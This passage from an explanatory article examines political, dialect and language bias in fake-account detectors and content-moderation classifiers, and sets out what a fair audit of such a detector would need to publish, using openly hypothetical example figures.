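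The test also treats every real channel as genuine. If some of the channels aligned with Iran were secretly working together, flagging them was correct. Antonakaki and Ioannidis assigned the political labels themselves, from channel descriptions and sample posts, and accept that people may dispute some of the labels.

Neither detector is content-blind, and the study gives no breakdown by political group for synchrony, the one that is.

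### Why some communities resemble campaigns

The detectors mostly flagged channels that resemble one another, such as aggregators that relay the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets that repeat each other's stories. A campaign also looks like a group of channels with unusually similar output.

This matters most when a campaign is quiet, because the *TeleTwin* score measures matching posts relative to how much the two channels publish. In two weeks, a channel in the quiet campaign publishes 140 ordinary posts and 14 that push the message. If all 14 match another campaign channel's posts and nothing else does, the pair scores 14/154, or 0.09. If the channels pushed the message four times a day instead of once, they would have 56 matching posts and score 56/196, or 0.29.

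Two genuine aggregators that publish 500 posts each and have 75 agency reports in common score 75/500, or 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 flags the loud campaign but not the aggregators, while any threshold low enough to flag the quiet campaign also flags the aggregators.

A metric that ignores content could still flag some viewpoints more often than others. In the *TeleTwin* data, the channels that forward other channels' posts most heavily are mainly pro-Russian or focused on alternative geopolitics. A rule that counted rapid forwards would probably flag these channels more often than mainstream Western outlets.

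A platform could reduce such errors by ignoring matches that trace back to a known news agency. This would help the aggregators, but not the residents who posted their association's template message, because that message came from a campaign.

### Dialect and language in content classifiers

Content classifiers make unequal errors for other reasons. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount this finding in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* and add that part of the problem lay with the people who labelled the data. These annotators called fewer tweets offensive when told the likely dialect.

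More recent models still show a difference. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used open toxicity model and found that it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in Standard American English. For "identity hate", the scores were 8.8 times as high. Ghimire is more worried about the threshold than the scores, because a seemingly neutral threshold turns higher scores into more removed posts. The averages don't show how many more posts would be removed, since that depends on where a platform sets the threshold.

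Language models may acquire the bias during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. It also cites a study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate on texts closer to that dialect, and often scored other texts higher.

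Sabadin and colleagues compared errors across languages by running five open moderation systems on test cases in eleven languages. Some cases were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives results for three of the systems. Its Hindi cases are written in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

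| System | Harmless cases flagged: English / Arabic / Hindi | Hateful cases missed: English / Arabic / Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 4% / 0% | 61% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26% / 29% / 20% | 9% / 63% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 69% / 57% | 1% / 16% / 40% |

The keyword list flags no posts by Hindi speakers because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the posts. The list therefore offers these speakers no protection, yet they would appear to be the best-treated group in an audit that measured only false positives.

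For the two language models, false positives varied across the eleven languages no more than chance would produce, but missed hate speech varied much more. Qwen3Guard's larger version was better than its smaller one at telling hateful from harmless cases in nine languages, but barely improved in Arabic and Hindi. A platform that upgrades its classifier may therefore widen the gap between languages.

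These rates are much higher than a platform would see on ordinary posts, because the test used deliberately difficult cases. The language models were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Sabadin and colleagues all work for or advise a company that develops a rival approach, which gives them an interest in the result. However, they didn't test the company's products, and they have released their code.

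### Political differences in language models

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether political associations affect how often language models wrongly flag harmless comments. They took 5,000 such comments from news websites and put a short phrase in front of each one, linking it to Republicans, Democrats or a neutral topic. They asked three language models to rate how toxic each version was. The table shows how much each political phrase raised the false-positive rate compared with the neutral phrase.

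| Model | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.2 points | 0.0 points |

The effects are small, and all three models are now old. But the design is good because the models judged the same comments each time, so the differences can't have come from anything Republicans or Democrats wrote. It's less clear who would lose more posts, since critics of Republicans also discuss Republicans.

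A platform can also introduce a political lean through its instructions to a model. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models fictional identities from the political extremes. The identities had little effect on overall accuracy, but they changed how readily the models labeled content as harmful. On a task about political targets, the models tended to defend their assigned side.

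No sensible platform would ask for a partisan moderator, but the experiment matters because a platform that checked only accuracy could reword its instructions and shift its errors towards one side without noticing.

The lean can also enter through training labels. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three language models with different political leanings labelled 48,330 texts for media bias by majority vote. Voting can cancel out the leanings if they go in different directions, but two models that lean the same way will outvote the third.

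### Unequal outcomes without unequal errors

A fair detector may still penalise one side of a debate more, because outside an experiment the two sides don't post the same things. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that a platform enforcing a neutral rule without bias will still sanction one side more often if that side's users share more misinformation.

The same reasoning applies to fake accounts. Suppose the power-line debate has 10,000 genuine accounts on each side. Operators run 500 fake accounts against the line and 50 in favour. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones, whichever side they take.

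| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 550 | 145 |
| Precision | 82% | 31% |

The opponents lose nearly four times as many accounts as the supporters and could easily mistake this for bias, but genuine people on both sides face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. The supporters have a less obvious complaint, which is that more than two thirds of their flagged accounts are genuine. A platform that acts on every flag without further checks would therefore be acting on much weaker evidence against supporters than against opponents.

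*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses data from Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections to other people's posts. X shows a note only if users who usually disagree rate it helpful, so fact-checkers with a shared political view can't decide which notes appear.

Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60 per cent of the 218,382 proposed notes in the data were on posts by Republicans. Users may propose notes simply because they dislike the author. Joe Biden's posts attracted 1,011 proposals, but only 13 became public. Of the 19,569 notes that users across the political divide rated helpful, 70 per cent were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans didn't post more overall, according to a separate random sample of posts.

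This is strong evidence that biased fact-checkers don't explain the whole difference. It doesn't measure false positives, because nobody independently checked how many accurate posts by each side received a note. It also concerns misleading claims, so it doesn't show which side runs more fake accounts.

### Who decides what to look for

Even a detector with equal error rates can lead to unequal enforcement, because people choose which subjects it covers, what threshold it uses and which clusters to investigate. These choices can favour one side without anyone intending it. For example, Antonakaki and Ioannidis limited their study to English and Russian, which excluded the large Israeli news channels that publish in Hebrew.

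The definition of misuse also leaves room for discretion. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in a 2020 *Slate* article, an extract of which the Berkman Klein Center published as *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020). She writes that deciding what counts as coordinated or inauthentic is "far from a value-free judgment call". Coordination and inauthenticity are matters of degree, and nearly everyone who posts online tries to please the algorithms a little. She expects people of all political persuasions to exploit the ambiguity.

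Facebook's main answer was that it meant something narrower by "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Debating the term with Douek on a Lawfare podcast, Gleicher argued that it describes a particularly troubling type of influence operation. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), by May 2021 the company's definition required fake accounts, and Facebook didn't regard content as a reliable signal.

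Meta now also lists particular deceptions in its wider rule on inauthentic behaviour. One is using a connected network of inauthentic accounts or pages to mislead people about how popular something is. Another is a foreign organisation posing as a local voice.

These replies answer part of the criticism. Whether an account uses a false identity is a more factual question than whether its owner is sincere. But staff still have to decide whether a genuine supporter with a second account belongs to a network, and a clear definition doesn't show that they treat both sides alike. Facebook said in 2021 that it had uncovered more than 150 campaigns in more than 50 countries, which is evidence that it looked widely but not that its mistakes affected both sides equally.

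Platforms also choose which cases to publish. Suppose a platform removes 20 networks on each side of the power-line debate but announces 15 from one side and five from the other. Readers would conclude that the first side cheats three times as often.

François and Douek explain in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that the reports began as a response to public and regulatory pressure over Russian interference in the 2016 American election. Platforms also give outsiders some of the underlying data, which researchers can use to study networks that a company has removed. To find out whether the company applies the same standard to everyone, they would also need data on the accounts it investigated and cleared.

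### What an audit would have to publish

An audit of the power-line detector might contain results like these, which are invented:

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts tested | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 (2.0%) | 25 (1.0%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.6% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Fake accounts tested | 200 | 200 |
| Missed | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 7–15% | 24–37% |

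The detector in this example flags fewer of supporters' genuine accounts and misses more of the fake accounts on their side, so both kinds of error favour supporters. A platform that published only the false-positive rates would hide the larger difference, which is in the share of fake accounts missed.

The audit also has to report how large a gap chance alone would produce. In the table, equal treatment would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 percentage points in false positives, compared with the 1 point observed. Chance produces much larger gaps when there are many small groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate is 10 per cent for each of ten groups, and an audit tests 100 cases from each, the best and worst groups will differ by 9.2 points on average. With 400 cases from each, the expected gap is still 4.6 points.

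A recommended test is to shuffle the results among the groups thousands of times and compare the real gap between groups with the gaps that appear by chance. Related cases should stay together in each shuffle, because ten channels that relay one news agency are likely to trigger the same mistake and so provide much less evidence than ten independent channels.

A useful audit needs far more accounts than *TeleTwin* had. If the usual error rate is 10 per cent, an audit needs about 200 cases per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one group's rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes roughly 2,300 genuine accounts per group.

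Besides these numbers, the platform would have to publish:

- the subjects, languages and countries in which it runs the detector, and any instructions it gives to a language model;
- how it established which accounts were genuine, who assigned them to groups and how often those people disagreed;
- the results for each group after human review and appeals, as well as the detector's original flags;
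- the number of investigations it opened, dropped and announced, by group.

Sorting people by political opinion creates a privacy risk, so an outside auditor could label a sample and give the platform only the totals. The auditor would also need access to accounts the detector didn't flag.

Publishing the threshold in advance would show that nobody had chosen it to catch one side, but operators could then stay just below it. A platform could instead give the threshold to the auditor before running the detector, and publish it after switching to a new threshold.
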